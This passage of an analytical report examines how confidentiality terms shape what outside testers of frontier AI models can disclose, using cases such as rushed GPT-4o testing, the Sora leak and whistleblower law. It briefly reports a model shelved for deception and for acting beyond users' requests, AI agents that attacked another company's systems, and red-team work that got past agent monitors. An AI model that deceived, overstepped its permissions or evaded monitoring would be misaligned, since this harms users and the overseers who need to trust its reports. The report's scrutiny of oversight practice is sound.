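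This makes the week look better planned than it does in the sources' account. But the fallback plan protected the launch date as well as the public, because a bad result would have changed which version OpenAI launched but apparently not when it launched.

Both sides agree that the testing took a week, but they disagree about whether that was enough. Nobody in the article claims that GPT-4o was dangerous, and the employees expected it to pass. They complained that OpenAI had decided the outcome in advance. That is a fair criticism even if the model is safe, because a company that gets used to passing models on schedule may also pass one that it shouldn't.

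According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, published the month after the Post's story, external red teamers worked on the model from early March to late June, so not all of the testing was done in a week. About six weeks of that period fell after the launch. OpenAI had held back some multimedia features for further safety work, so part of this later testing probably came before those features reached the public.

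Two former employees had criticised OpenAI's safety work under their own names. Jan Leike, who resigned days after the GPT-4o launch, wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders said in a podcast interview that he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. Saunders had left in February, so he did not witness the May tests. Both men's criticisms were general, and the details about the week and the party came from people who spoke anonymously.

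### From months to days

Held told the Post that OpenAI would allow more time in future. But in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* added that some evaluators had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4.

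City AM quoted a person currently testing for OpenAI, who called the hurry "reckless" and said the company should be more cautious now than before. That description could fit an employee or an external tester. The article also reported that some researchers inside OpenAI said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with making biological weapons, so at least some of the complaints came from staff. An external tester who spoke this way about an unreleased model would probably have broken an NDA, which would give a newspaper good reason to keep the description vague.

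OpenAI denied that it had compromised on safety, according to All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*. When Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, the policy behind the protocol it had used on GPT-4o. This hardly answered the complaint about how long OpenAI had spent testing, since a policy describes what a company intends to test.

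The comparison with GPT-4 somewhat exaggerates the decline. Each outside expert spent only 10 to 40 hours on GPT-4 during those six months, while one METR employee working full-time on o3 for 15 working days would have spent about 120 hours. An evaluation organisation may also arrive with tests ready to run, which the first red teamers did not have. But extra staff can't replace the time testers need to report a fault, wait for the developer to repair it and try again, as Paul Röttger did with GPT-4.

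Given METR's figure of 15 days, "less than a week" did not apply to every tester. The two claims are compatible, since the Financial Times was describing certain testers and METR may have been among those given more time. But readers in April 2025 had no list of who had tested o3 and for how long, and the system card published days later gave only METR's figure.

Anonymous sources may not have had such a list either. A former employee told Obsolete that OpenAI compartmentalized details of its safety procedures. "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it," the person wrote. An insider who saw a three-day test might reasonably think OpenAI was being careless. That could be correct, or another team could have spent a month on the same question without the insider knowing. Secrecy within a company makes its critics' claims less reliable and its own reassurances harder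 to believe.

### Models kept from British testers

More recently, officials and other unnamed sources complained about a test that apparently did not take place. On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until American authorities had tested them.

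In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) noted that AISI usually tests models before public release, and that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted one. According to Politico's sources, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Kelly asked both companies to confirm the story, but neither had answered by publication.

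A senior US official defended the policy to Politico, saying that "they're American companies" and that the government treated every new frontier model this way. The public therefore had the government's own explanation as well as the leak, but learned of the missing test only after the models were on sale. AISI could presumably then try them as any customer could, though this is a poor substitute for testing a version without safeguards while there is still time to change the model.

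The case shows a weakness in relying on published evaluations to reveal poor testing. METR could write that it had too little time because it had done an evaluation and had a report to publish. A tester who gets no access has no such report, so the public learns of the refusal only if the developer lists the people it turned away or somebody tells a journalist.

### The Sora leak

On 26 November 2024, a group of artists with early access to Sora, OpenAI's then-unreleased video generator, deliberately leaked it. They publicly posted a way for anyone to use it on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models (Fortune, 2024). Shibu puts the group at 16 artists in *Testers Leak OpenAI's New AI Video Generator*.

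When the artists released access to Sora, they also published an open letter to "corporate AI overlords", which Elwes (2024) later republished on a website about the protest. They wrote that OpenAI had invited them as "early testers, red teamers and creative partners", but they had concluded that it really wanted "art washing", using their names to persuade people that Sora was good for artists. They complained that hundreds of artists were finding bugs and giving feedback without pay for a company worth $150 billion. They also objected that OpenAI had to approve every output before they could share it.

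TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora Video Tool Leaked by Artists Recruited as Beta Testers* reported that the artists accused OpenAI of wanting only positive feedback. They objected to the terms on which they were helping to build AI, but said they weren't against the technology itself.

OpenAI rejected the accusations. According to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024), the company said that the artists were volunteers who did not have to give feedback or use the tool, and that they had helped the company choose new features and safeguards. It said they only had to use Sora responsibly and keep confidential details to themselves.

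Both descriptions may be accurate. A programme can be voluntary and still be a bad deal, particularly for artists who fear that if they refuse, they will lose early access to a tool their competitors have. OpenAI's right to approve outputs could also turn a test into publicity, even if no one praises the product, because the company could approve the attractive videos and ignore requests to publish the embarrassing ones.

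OpenAI's answer also makes it fairly clear that the artists had broken a confidentiality agreement by letting strangers use an unreleased product. The leak lasted about three hours. OpenAI then shut down access for everyone in the early programme, apparently including the hundreds of artists who had leaked nothing, even those who were happy with the arrangement or wanted to report faults quietly.

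The Sora leak is better evidence for developers' fear of leaks than the case of LLaMA, Meta's research model, because the people who leaked Sora were testers of a hosted product. It also supports the usual argument for secrecy, because if Sora's safeguards had been unfinished, anyone who found the link could have used it to make harmful videos during those three hours.

The public learned very little about safety from the leak. The artists didn't describe any faults that OpenAI had ignored or accuse the company of launching too early. Their letter revealed how OpenAI treated its testers, which they could have described without giving anyone access to Sora. They would still have risked a dispute over the terms of the programme, but they would have had a stronger case for speaking. But a letter about unpaid feedback would probably have attracted far less attention without the leak.

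### GPT-6.1 Astra

Testing sometimes stops a release. On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI confirmed the news the same day. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them.

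OpenAI gave up a potentially valuable model when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, wrote that people had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models in the previous week. Critics would expect a company releasing models that quickly to approve the next one without much scrutiny, but OpenAI did not.

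The decision weakens the claim that OpenAI's tests are only for show, but it doesn't prove that they always get enough time. Testers in a hurry can spot serious deception if the model deceives people often, and still miss a fault that appears once in a thousand attempts. The case also doesn't help outsiders judge the releases that went ahead, because they don't know how close GPT-6 Astra or its related models came to the same limit.

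The reports credit OpenAI's internal tests and do not mention external testers. If outsiders tested the model under OpenAI's supplier terms, they would need OpenAI's approval to say anything about how the model behaved, even to agree with the company's decision.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI would have announced the cancellation if the Journal hadn't reported it. The company had good reason to, since the story shows it putting safety ahead of a product. But it hadn't done so before the report, and a company that cancels an unannounced launch can usually keep quiet about it.

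### Which facts needed a leak

The table lists the main disclosures and how each one first came out.

| What became public | How it came out | The company's response | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR tested o3 for 15 days | System card | OpenAI published it | OpenAI |
| METR thought its time with o3 was short | METR's own report | OpenAI left the remark out of its summary | TechCrunch |
| Anthropic's tests could no longer clearly rule out a dangerous level of research skill | System card | Anthropic published it | Anthropic |
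| OpenAI ran its catastrophic-risk tests of GPT-4o in a week | Anonymous sources | Confirmed; OpenAI said it was enough | Sun Journal |
| OpenAI planned the GPT-4o party before the tests | Anonymous source | Not addressed in its quoted statement | Sun Journal |
| Some evaluators had less than a week in 2025 | Anonymous sources | Denied compromising on safety | City AM |
| The White House asked companies to keep models from AISI | Anonymous sources | Neither company answered Kelly in time | Kelly |
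| Sora's testers were unpaid and unhappy with their terms | Open breach | OpenAI said taking part was voluntary | The Decoder |
| GPT-6.1 Astra failed OpenAI's safety tests | Newspaper report | Confirmed the same day | Ray |

Official documents gave numbers and technical limits, such as the length of METR's test, but most of the evidence about motives and pressure came from leaks and anonymous interviews. No system card in these cases disclosed that staff had complained about a deadline or that managers had fixed the launch date in advance. Readers need these facts to tell a short test from a rushed one, since a team might finish in a week because its tools are good or because the launch date is already set.

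Anonymous sources disclosed information about the testing process but did not reveal any specific danger in a released model. OpenAI confirmed the week of GPT-4o tests once a newspaper had the story, so it evidently didn't think that fact had to stay secret under all circumstances.

Employees seem to have made more of these complaints public than external testers have. The Post's account came largely from people with knowledge of OpenAI's internal process, and the Sora artists were the only people in the cases discussed here who clearly spoke as outside testers without permission. Employees hear about launch dates and arguments between teams, while an outside tester may know only that she had access from Monday to Friday. External testers may therefore have stayed silent because of their NDAs or because they had less to tell.

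## Do confidentiality terms keep unfavourable findings from the public?

An external tester who says nothing after a launch may have found nothing wrong, or may have found a serious fault that was never made public. Findings can stay unpublished for several reasons, some of which apply even without an NDA.

### How a finding can go missing

A developer with a right of approval can stop a tester from publishing by refusing permission or by not answering her request. Either should leave behind a draft, a dated request and perhaps a reply. A court or journalist who obtained those documents could prove what happened. Without them, outsiders can see only that the developer named a tester and that no report appeared, which also happens when the tester never meant to write one.

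Sometimes outsiders know that a report exists but not what is in it. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot audit in which AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, tested Google's Gemini on prompts that Google couldn't see. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and the public got no safety score. The pilot was a trial of the method, so the missing score isn't evidence that Gemini did well or badly.

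Developers can also approve a report but cut parts of it. Comparing the draft with the published text would reveal the cuts, and a note from the tester would at least reveal that cuts were made. OpenAI told Reuters that its reviewers can say when it has made large cuts, according to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*.

Changes of wording are harder for readers to detect than redactions. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported on OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), the investigators also changed its structure, emphasis and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments. They wrote that they had omitted nothing else relevant to their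 conclusions, apart from exclusions they identified. Some of the changes may well have improved the report, but readers can't tell whether any sentence was originally harsher.

A late approval to publish can harm public scrutiny nearly as much as a refusal. If a report comes out four months after the launch, customers have already chosen the product and the developer may have replaced the model. To detect the delay, readers would need to know when the tester finished, when she submitted her draft, when the developer launched the model and when the report appeared, but they usually get only the launch and report dates.

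A chilling effect leaves no paper trail, because a frightened tester never asks for permission to disclose her findings. She may even be wrong about what her contract forbids. Outsiders can learn about her silence if she later explains it, or they can watch whether people start to talk when the rules change. Some of the fear would remain even if NDAs ended. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing their access or facing legal threats.

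Finally, a developer has less need to silence testers if it chooses agreeable ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that assessors who need access to future models may avoid findings that could jeopardise it. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, imagines an evaluator who receives a job offer, at four times his salary, from the company he is assessing. He writes a favourable report because he wants the job, or at least to be invited back if he doesn't get it, and not because of his NDA.

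Bak-Coleman, a critic of the evaluation industry, complains that its own rules on independence cover only whether evaluators work for the developer at the time of the test, whereas the scientific journal PNAS treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. In one real case he cites, an evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic while helping to assess it. He doesn't show that the talks affected the assessment, which would be very hard to do. The best evidence that a developer selects evaluators by their past findings would be a list of everyone it had considered, invited and dropped, with each one's findings. A developer can also decline to be tested by a particular organisation, as Anthropic did with Britain's AISI in September 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

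Suppressed findings are very hard to count. Calculating the share of findings that developers suppress would require knowing everything testers found, and most of that is confidential. The cases that become public are those in which suppression failed, and they don't show whether there are few others or many.

It is also hard to agree on which withheld findings count as suppression. Almost everyone wants developers to withhold a recipe for a toxin. A developer may also block a claim because it is false, and then say the tester is mistaken while the tester says she was censored. An outsider would have to see the evidence to decide who is right.

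### What silence tells the public

A simple calculation, using invented numbers, shows why it matters whether testers are free to speak, even if nobody can count the suppressed findings.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 model releases, 200 are unsafe. Testers publicly complain about 160 of the unsafe releases if they haven't signed an NDA, but only 40 if they have. They never complain about a safe release.

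| | Without an NDA | With an NDA |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe releases | 200 | 200 |
| Unsafe releases that testers complain about | 160 | 40 |
| Unsafe releases that testers stay silent about | 40 | 160 |
| Safe releases, all met with silence | 800 | 800 |
| All releases met with silence | 840 | 960 |
| Chance that a release met with silence is unsafe | 40 ÷ 840 = 4.8% | 160 ÷ 960 = 16.7% |

This is an application of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence:

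P(unsafe | silence) = P(unsafe) × P(silence | unsafe) ÷ P(silence)

With an NDA, that is 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 0.96, or 16.7%.

Before testers say anything, the public should put the chance that a release is unsafe at 20%. If testers are free to speak and stay silent, that chance falls to 4.8%, which is reassuring, but if they are under an NDA it falls only to 16.7%, so the public learns little from their silence.

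Someone who doesn't know about the NDA is in the worst position. He hears no complaints, assumes that testers would have complained about any problem, and puts the risk at 4.8% when it is three and a half times as high. A developer could correct his mistake by publishing its contract terms, without releasing any more of the findings.

More testers would make silence better evidence that a release is safe, but perhaps not by much. Suppose a release has a 20% chance of being unsafe. Five testers under an NDA each have an independent 20% chance of complaining if it is unsafe, and none would complain if it is safe. The chance that all five stay silent about an unsafe release is 0.8 to the fifth power, or 33%, so if nobody complains, there is still a 7.6% chance that the release is unsafe. But testers who signed the same contract and fear the same company are unlikely to decide independently.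 If all five would always make the same choice, that chance is 16.7%, the same as with one tester.

The example also assumes that testers never raise a false alarm. Suppose instead that, without an NDA, they wrongly complain about 10% of safe releases. That adds 80 false complaints to the 160 true ones, which is a real burden on developers. But silence remains almost as informative, since a release that draws no complaint then has a 5.3% chance of being unsafe.

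The calculation depends heavily on how much an NDA reduces complaints. Nobody has measured this for AI testers, but researchers have studied similar contracts in other fields.

### Sponsors' rights in clinical trials

Drug companies often pay academic doctors to test their products, and the contracts may let the company review or block the results. Outsiders can study these terms because ethics committees must approve and keep a copy of the protocol, the plan for the trial.

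*Constraints on publication rights in industry-initiated clinical trials* (Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2006) covers 44 trial protocols that Danish committees approved in 1994 and 1995. In 22 of them, the sponsor owned the data or had to approve the manuscript. Another 18 contained other constraints, and four had none. None of the published articles about these trials mentioned the constraints. The researchers found similar terms in 44 protocols from 2004.

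They also found many ways for a sponsor to delay publication without refusing it. A sponsor that disagreed with the doctors' analysis could demand a new one. It could also say there was no money for the analysis, or that it had to wait for a patent. An AI developer with a right of approval could similarly delay publication by asking a tester to rerun her experiments on a newer checkpoint.

This study could not show how often sponsors blocked publication. According to a commentary from the time, *Evidence About How Commercial Firms Control the Research They "Sponsor"* (2006), the older group included only trials that had led to a publication, so it left out any trial that a sponsor had completely suppressed.

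In *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016) examined the protocols of 647 clinical trials with industry involvement, whether or not a publication followed. Six committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved the trials between 2000 and 2003. Of the 456 protocols that mentioned a publication agreement, 393 (86%) gave the company a right to disapprove or at least review manuscripts. Kasenda and colleagues had meant to count disapproval and review separately, but the wording was often too ambiguous, so the 86% includes some protocols that only let the company comment.

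Of 268 published trials whose agreements the researchers could read, 197 (74%) had journal articles that didn't mention the agreement. The articles for 25 trials suggested that the authors had been free to publish, but 18 of those trials had protocols that contained restrictions.

Kasenda and colleagues found publications for 61% of trials in which the company could review or disapprove manuscripts (240 of 393) and for 72% of trials with no such constraint (28 of 39). With only 39 trials in the second group, the gap could easily be chance. The groups also differed in other ways, since the doctors had sponsored most of the unconstrained trials. Across the whole sample, industry-sponsored and investigator-sponsored trials were published equally often, at 60%. The researchers didn't ask the doctors whether companies had used their rights to review or disapprove manuscripts.

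The trial studies provide good evidence that companies obtain rights over publication and that readers aren't told about those rights. Both points probably apply to AI, where developers also control the product and set the terms. The studies provide much weaker evidence that companies use these rights to suppress bad results.

Academic doctors need publications for their careers, which gives them a reason to resist a sponsor, while many AI testers are paid for a private report. Kasenda and colleagues could identify 18 misleading articles because independent ethics committees had the original agreements on file. AI has no equivalent files, so a researcher who wanted to check AI testers' reports in the same way would have to ask the developers for the contracts.

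### State laws on employees' NDAs

Changes in the law make it easier to measure how NDAs affect what people say. In 2019 and 2020, California, New Jersey and Illinois stopped employers from using NDAs to hide certain kinds of unlawful conduct at work. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) uses these laws to study reviews on Glassdoor, a website where workers rate their employers.

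They compared the change in reviews in the three states with the change in states that kept their old rules. They also checked whether the change was larger in industries that use more NDAs. NDAs covered about 41% of workers in construction, for example, and 70% in professional, scientific and technical services. If something unrelated, such as a recession in California, had made reviews harsher, there would be no obvious reason for the change to be larger in industries with more NDAs.

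The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) gives results from the final version of the study, which used millions of reviews. The average employer's rating fell by about 6%, or a fifth of a star for a company with 3.5 stars. Mentions of harassment rose by 24%. Workers wrote about 8% more in the section on a job's disadvantages but no more in the section on its advantages. Ratings fell mainly at companies that already had low ones, which suggests that NDAs had made it hard to tell bad employers from mediocre ones.

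In the earlier version, Sockin and colleagues also found that workers became 20% less likely to hide details such as their job title, which help readers judge a complaint. Complaints to federal agencies also rose. The researchers think workers were reporting more of their bad experiences rather than having more of them, which seems right, since the laws gave employers no reason to behave worse.

Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025), in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, found a similar effect in the press. After states weakened NDAs about misconduct, the affected companies received more news coverage than comparable companies elsewhere, and the articles became more negative. The increase came mainly from stories about legal problems and corporate responsibility. Share prices also reacted more strongly to the articles, apparently because investors thought the coverage contained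 new information.

These studies are the best evidence that confidentiality contracts suppress unfavourable information. The 24% rise in mentions of harassment implies that the old NDAs had suppressed about a fifth of them. If an NDA cut AI testers' complaints in the invented example by the same proportion, from 80% to 65% of unsafe releases, a release that drew no complaints would still have an 8.1% chance of being unsafe. That is higher than 4.8% but much lower than 16.7%.

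The true effect on testers could be larger, for several reasons. Glassdoor reviewers are anonymous and numerous, while a developer could often guess which of its 20 testers had spoken to a newspaper. The laws also removed only part of the restriction, so the studies can't show what would happen if people were free to discuss everything. Holstead and colleagues found that the extra news came mostly from companies with large workforces, which offer journalists far more possible sources than a small team of testers does.

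Other differences could make the effect smaller. Besides narrowing NDAs, the state laws banned retaliation, and California's also covered non-disparagement agreements, so some of the new candour may have come from those protections. Sockin and colleagues attribute 20–30% of the effect to media attention to NDAs around the time the laws passed. A quiet change to one developer's contracts would attract less notice, and some testers might not realise they were free to talk.

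The laws also concerned unlawful conduct. A developer that tests a model for six days and releases it with known faults may not have broken any law, so a similar law for testers might leave much of what they know confidential.

### Evidence from AI testing itself

Nobody seems to have published a survey of AI evaluators on how often developers have blocked, cut or delayed their findings. Such a survey would be useful, although some evaluators might need permission to answer.

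*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a systematic comparison of developers' documents with testers' own reports. It scores 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems from 2023 to 2025, giving 2 points for comprehensive information on a topic, 1 for minimal and 0 for none. The reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators tested and 1.15 on how they tested it, but only 0.35 on access and resources, which includes testing time. The lowest average, 0.15, was for how the evaluators were chosen and paid.

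Thirteen of the 20 documents came from developers and seven from outsiders: METR, Apollo Research and Britain's AISI. Comparing the two groups' published scores gives a mixed picture. The outsiders were more forthcoming about the limitations of their tests, averaging 1.7 against 1.1 for developers. Consistent with this, METR remarked on its short time with o3, and OpenAI left that remark out of its own summary.

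But the outside evaluators were no better at explaining their relationship with the developer. None of their seven reports scored any points for explaining how the evaluators were chosen or paid, and only three gave even minimal information about access and resources.

Confidentiality might explain those omissions, since OpenAI's published contract terms cover much of this information. But habit might explain them equally well, since most of the developers' documents omitted the same facts, and a developer doesn't need permission to describe its own testing. Staufer and colleagues measured what the reports contained and didn't investigate why anything was missing. Evaluators may also have become more open since early 2025.

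There is some testimony that developers cut material relevant to safety. A person familiar with evaluators' past dealings with AI companies told Reuters that information companies regard as intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk, which can lead to arguments and redactions (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*, 2026). The source was anonymous and gave no numbers, but the claim is plausible because a detail such as how a developer monitors its AI agents could be both a trade secret and the main reason to think the agents are safe.

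*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) makes the broader criticism that developers largely control what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays, what is published and how people interpret it. If that is right, a study of refused approvals would miss most of the problem, because a developer that never asks anyone to test for a danger has no unfavourable finding about it to suppress.

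The direct evidence shows that developers can withhold findings, that they sometimes cut material from reports, and that reports often lack the context readers need. It doesn't show how often developers have hidden a serious danger. METR's statements that redactions didn't change its conclusions suggest that this isn't routine, but METR is an organisation that was able to publish.

### What confidentiality may make possible

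Defenders of NDAs can accept that the contracts keep some findings private and still argue that the public is better off with them.

Defenders of confidentiality terms can argue that the terms make outside testing possible. A developer usually doesn't have to let outsiders test an unreleased model, and it may refuse if it can't rely on their discretion. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators with access to a model's safety classifiers could learn how to get round them, which would help an attacker if it leaked. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious people. The company therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them share their evidence and conclusions. On this view, testers bound by confidentiality can still tell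 the public something, and without the terms there would be no testers.

The invented example partly supports this argument. If the developer responds to a ban on NDAs by turning testers away, the public hears no complaints about any release, and the chance that a release is unsafe stays at 20%, which is only slightly worse than 16.7%.

Developers might turn testers away if NDAs were restricted. Evidence from employment suggests that companies sometimes react badly to limits on secrecy. Chen, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market*, found that startups hired fewer women after states weakened NDAs, apparently because the companies saw a greater legal risk. The same startups promoted more women and lost more male managers, so the laws had benefits too. The effect on access to AI models could be stronger, because a developer can launch a model without external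 testers, whereas a startup needs employees.

Predictions of harm from limiting confidentiality can be exaggerated. Critics expected serious damage from California's STAND Act, which limited secret settlements in harassment and assault cases. Researchers found that the dramatic harms didn't occur, according to a policy brief from Stanford's Deborah L. Rhode Center on the Legal Profession (2026). AI developers also have reasons to keep inviting testers, because they want to find faults before their customers do and they benefit from a favourable report by a respected outsider.

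Defenders can also point out that a private report may get a fault fixed. When METR tested Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents in March 2026, one staff member spent three weeks trying to get past them and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites this as evidence that close access can reveal weaknesses before they cause an incident. Paul Röttger's harmful prompts stopped working on GPT-4 after he reported them to OpenAI, with no need for press coverage.

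Repairs prompted by private reports could matter more than anything testers say in public. In the example of 1,000 releases, if private reports under an NDA led developers to repair half of the 200 unsafe ones before launch, 100 would remain unsafe. If testers complained publicly about 20 of those, the public would see 980 releases without a complaint, of which 80 (8.2%) would be unsafe. Silence would still be less reassuring than if testers were free to speak. But a person who cares mainly about safe products might prefer this outcome to 200 unsafe releases and 160 public complaints.

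However, the fixes often don't depend on the NDA, although the argument assumes they do. A tester could set a deadline for publication, as security researchers do for software bugs. She would still report a fault privately first, and the developer might repair it faster knowing she would eventually publish.

A third defence is that anyone can test a model once it is public. Longpre and colleagues say that independent researchers far outnumber contracted ones, bring a wider range of expertise, have fewer conflicts of interest, and can respond faster to new problems. They cite an outside audit that tested LinkedIn's candidate-ranking system for gender and racial bias and produced insights that complemented the company's own tests.

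Outsiders can find many faults soon after release, so confidentiality terms do little to keep those faults from the public. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, for example, thousands of doctors can discover it in the first week, even if a tester who saw it earlier had to keep quiet. But that doesn't help the patients who took the advice before a doctor noticed. Independent researchers also see only the finished product from the outside. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* cites earlier work arguing that this isn't enough for many rigorous audits.

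### What later testing cannot recover

The public can learn some facts only if the people who were there disclose them. Prompting a released model can't reveal what the developer knew before the launch, or whether a tester advised a delay.

The public also can't rerun tests on versions that the developer never released, or on a launch version that the developer has since changed.

Users also cannot find out which checks were left unfinished. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that AISI could not properly test GPT-5.5 to "verify the effectiveness of the final configuration". Anyone with an account could later try to break the model's safeguards, but they would not learn from this that a government institute with far more expertise had been unable to finish its own check before OpenAI released the model.

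Some risks come from AI companies' internal use of their most capable models to write code and do research. These risks depend partly on what the models can access and who monitors them, and customers who test the released model learn very little about either. If the few outsiders who have seen the internal systems can't describe them, the public has to rely on the developer's account.

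## When does the law protect a tester who speaks despite an NDA?

An NDA doesn't always oblige a tester to keep quiet. Courts refuse to enforce some promises of silence, and several laws forbid companies to punish people who report wrongdoing. Whether these rules help a tester depends mostly on whom she tells and the terms on which she worked. Nearly all of them protect a confidential report to a public authority more than a newspaper interview. Many also protect the developer's employees more than contractors and volunteers, so outside testers, who are rarely employees, often get less protection.

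If a tester speaks despite an NDA, the developer may sue her for breach, or it may stop working with her, as OpenAI did with Labenz. A rule that voids part of the NDA can protect her from the lawsuit, but she may need a separate rule against retaliation to keep her access.

### Reports to the SEC

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates American investment markets. Its Rule 21F-17(a) forbids impeding anyone from contacting SEC staff about a possible securities violation. Even threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement can break the rule, according to the official text, eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*.

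The rule doesn't mention employees, so it should protect a paid contractor and an unpaid red teamer equally. Bishop, in *SEC Settles More Rule 21F-17(a) Cases, But Has It Exceeded Its Authority?*, calls it "outrageously broad" because on its face it applies to anyone who impedes a whistleblower. The law firm Paul Hastings advises investment companies to check that their agreements with investors comply with the rule. In January 2024 J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million to settle a case about agreements it had asked clients to sign.

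A contract can break the rule even if it has not stopped anyone from reporting. The SEC's first case, in 2015, concerned KBR, an engineering company whose confidentiality agreement could be read as forbidding employees to contact the SEC. Holland & Knight's *Overblown?* (2022) explains that the SEC did not allege that the wording had deterred anyone. KBR settled and added a sentence saying that people could report possible violations. OpenAI's published supplier terms require its consent for disclosure and show no exception for voluntary reports, so they are open to the same objection unless the full contract contains such an exception.

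But the rule covers only reports to the SEC about possible violations of securities law. A company might violate that law if a tester reported that its chatbot would help a poisoner and the company then told investors that outside experts had found no serious faults. The chatbot's fault alone would not be a violation. The rule can also apply to developers without publicly traded shares, since private companies raise money from investors too, and the SEC has enforced the rule against one.

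### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement clause. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the choice facing Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher with nearly $2 million at stake, who refused to sign.

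Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the provision. Within days the company told former employees that it would not enforce the non-disparagement clauses, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

In July the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that the company made staff waive their right to a reward for reporting violations and get its consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make such disclosures. The SEC does not usually reveal whether it is investigating a complaint.

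OpenAI's reversal in May did little for outside testers. They had no equity to lose, and nothing in the episode shows that they had signed non-disparagement clauses. Even former employees gained only the freedom to criticise the company and still had to keep its secrets.

The SEC complaint is more relevant to testers, because Rule 21F-17 would apply to similar wording in a tester's NDA. The episode also suggests publicity can change a contract faster than the law does. OpenAI backed down within a week of the first article, before the Post had reported the complaint.

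### Trade secrets and unenforceable promises

Federal law gives broader immunity for disclosing trade secrets. Under 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), nobody is liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers trade secrets included in a court filing made under seal.

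The immunity protects any individual, whether or not the developer employs or pays her. Congress required companies to mention it in their confidentiality agreements with employees, contractors and consultants. A company that leaves out the notice can still sue a worker, but it can't recover extra damages or legal fees from her under the federal trade-secret statute.

However, the immunity covers claims under trade-secret law and doesn't expressly cover breach of contract, so a tester may have less protection when she reveals less sensitive information. A tester who tells an official how a developer trained its model has an express defence against a trade-secret claim. But if she tells the same official that she had ten days for testing, that may be too ordinary to be a trade secret, and the developer could sue her under the NDA instead. She would then have to persuade a court not to enforce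 it.

American courts can refuse to enforce a promise when a public policy against it clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. In *EEOC v. Astra USA* (1996), a federal appeals court upheld an order barring a company from using settlement agreements to keep employees from talking to the agency investigating sexual harassment there. The agency could hardly investigate if companies could pay witnesses not to talk to it.

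Judges are less sympathetic to people who take more than they need. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), an employee who suspected fraud against the government copied about 11 gigabytes of her employer's files. An appeals court held her liable for breaking her confidentiality agreement because she had taken so much without regard to whether it was relevant. A tester would therefore do better to give an official only the transcripts that show the fault, rather than everything on her laptop.

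Public policy is also an uncertain defence, because the tester learns whether it works only after the developer has sued her. The defence is weakest when she has spoken to the press. A court can see why an agency needs evidence of a crime, but it may well think the tester could have gone to the agency before calling a journalist.

### California

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) forbids these developers from making or enforcing a contract that prevents a "covered employee" from reporting certain dangers to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or suitable people inside the company. It also bans retaliation. If the employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence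 that it would have dismissed her anyway.

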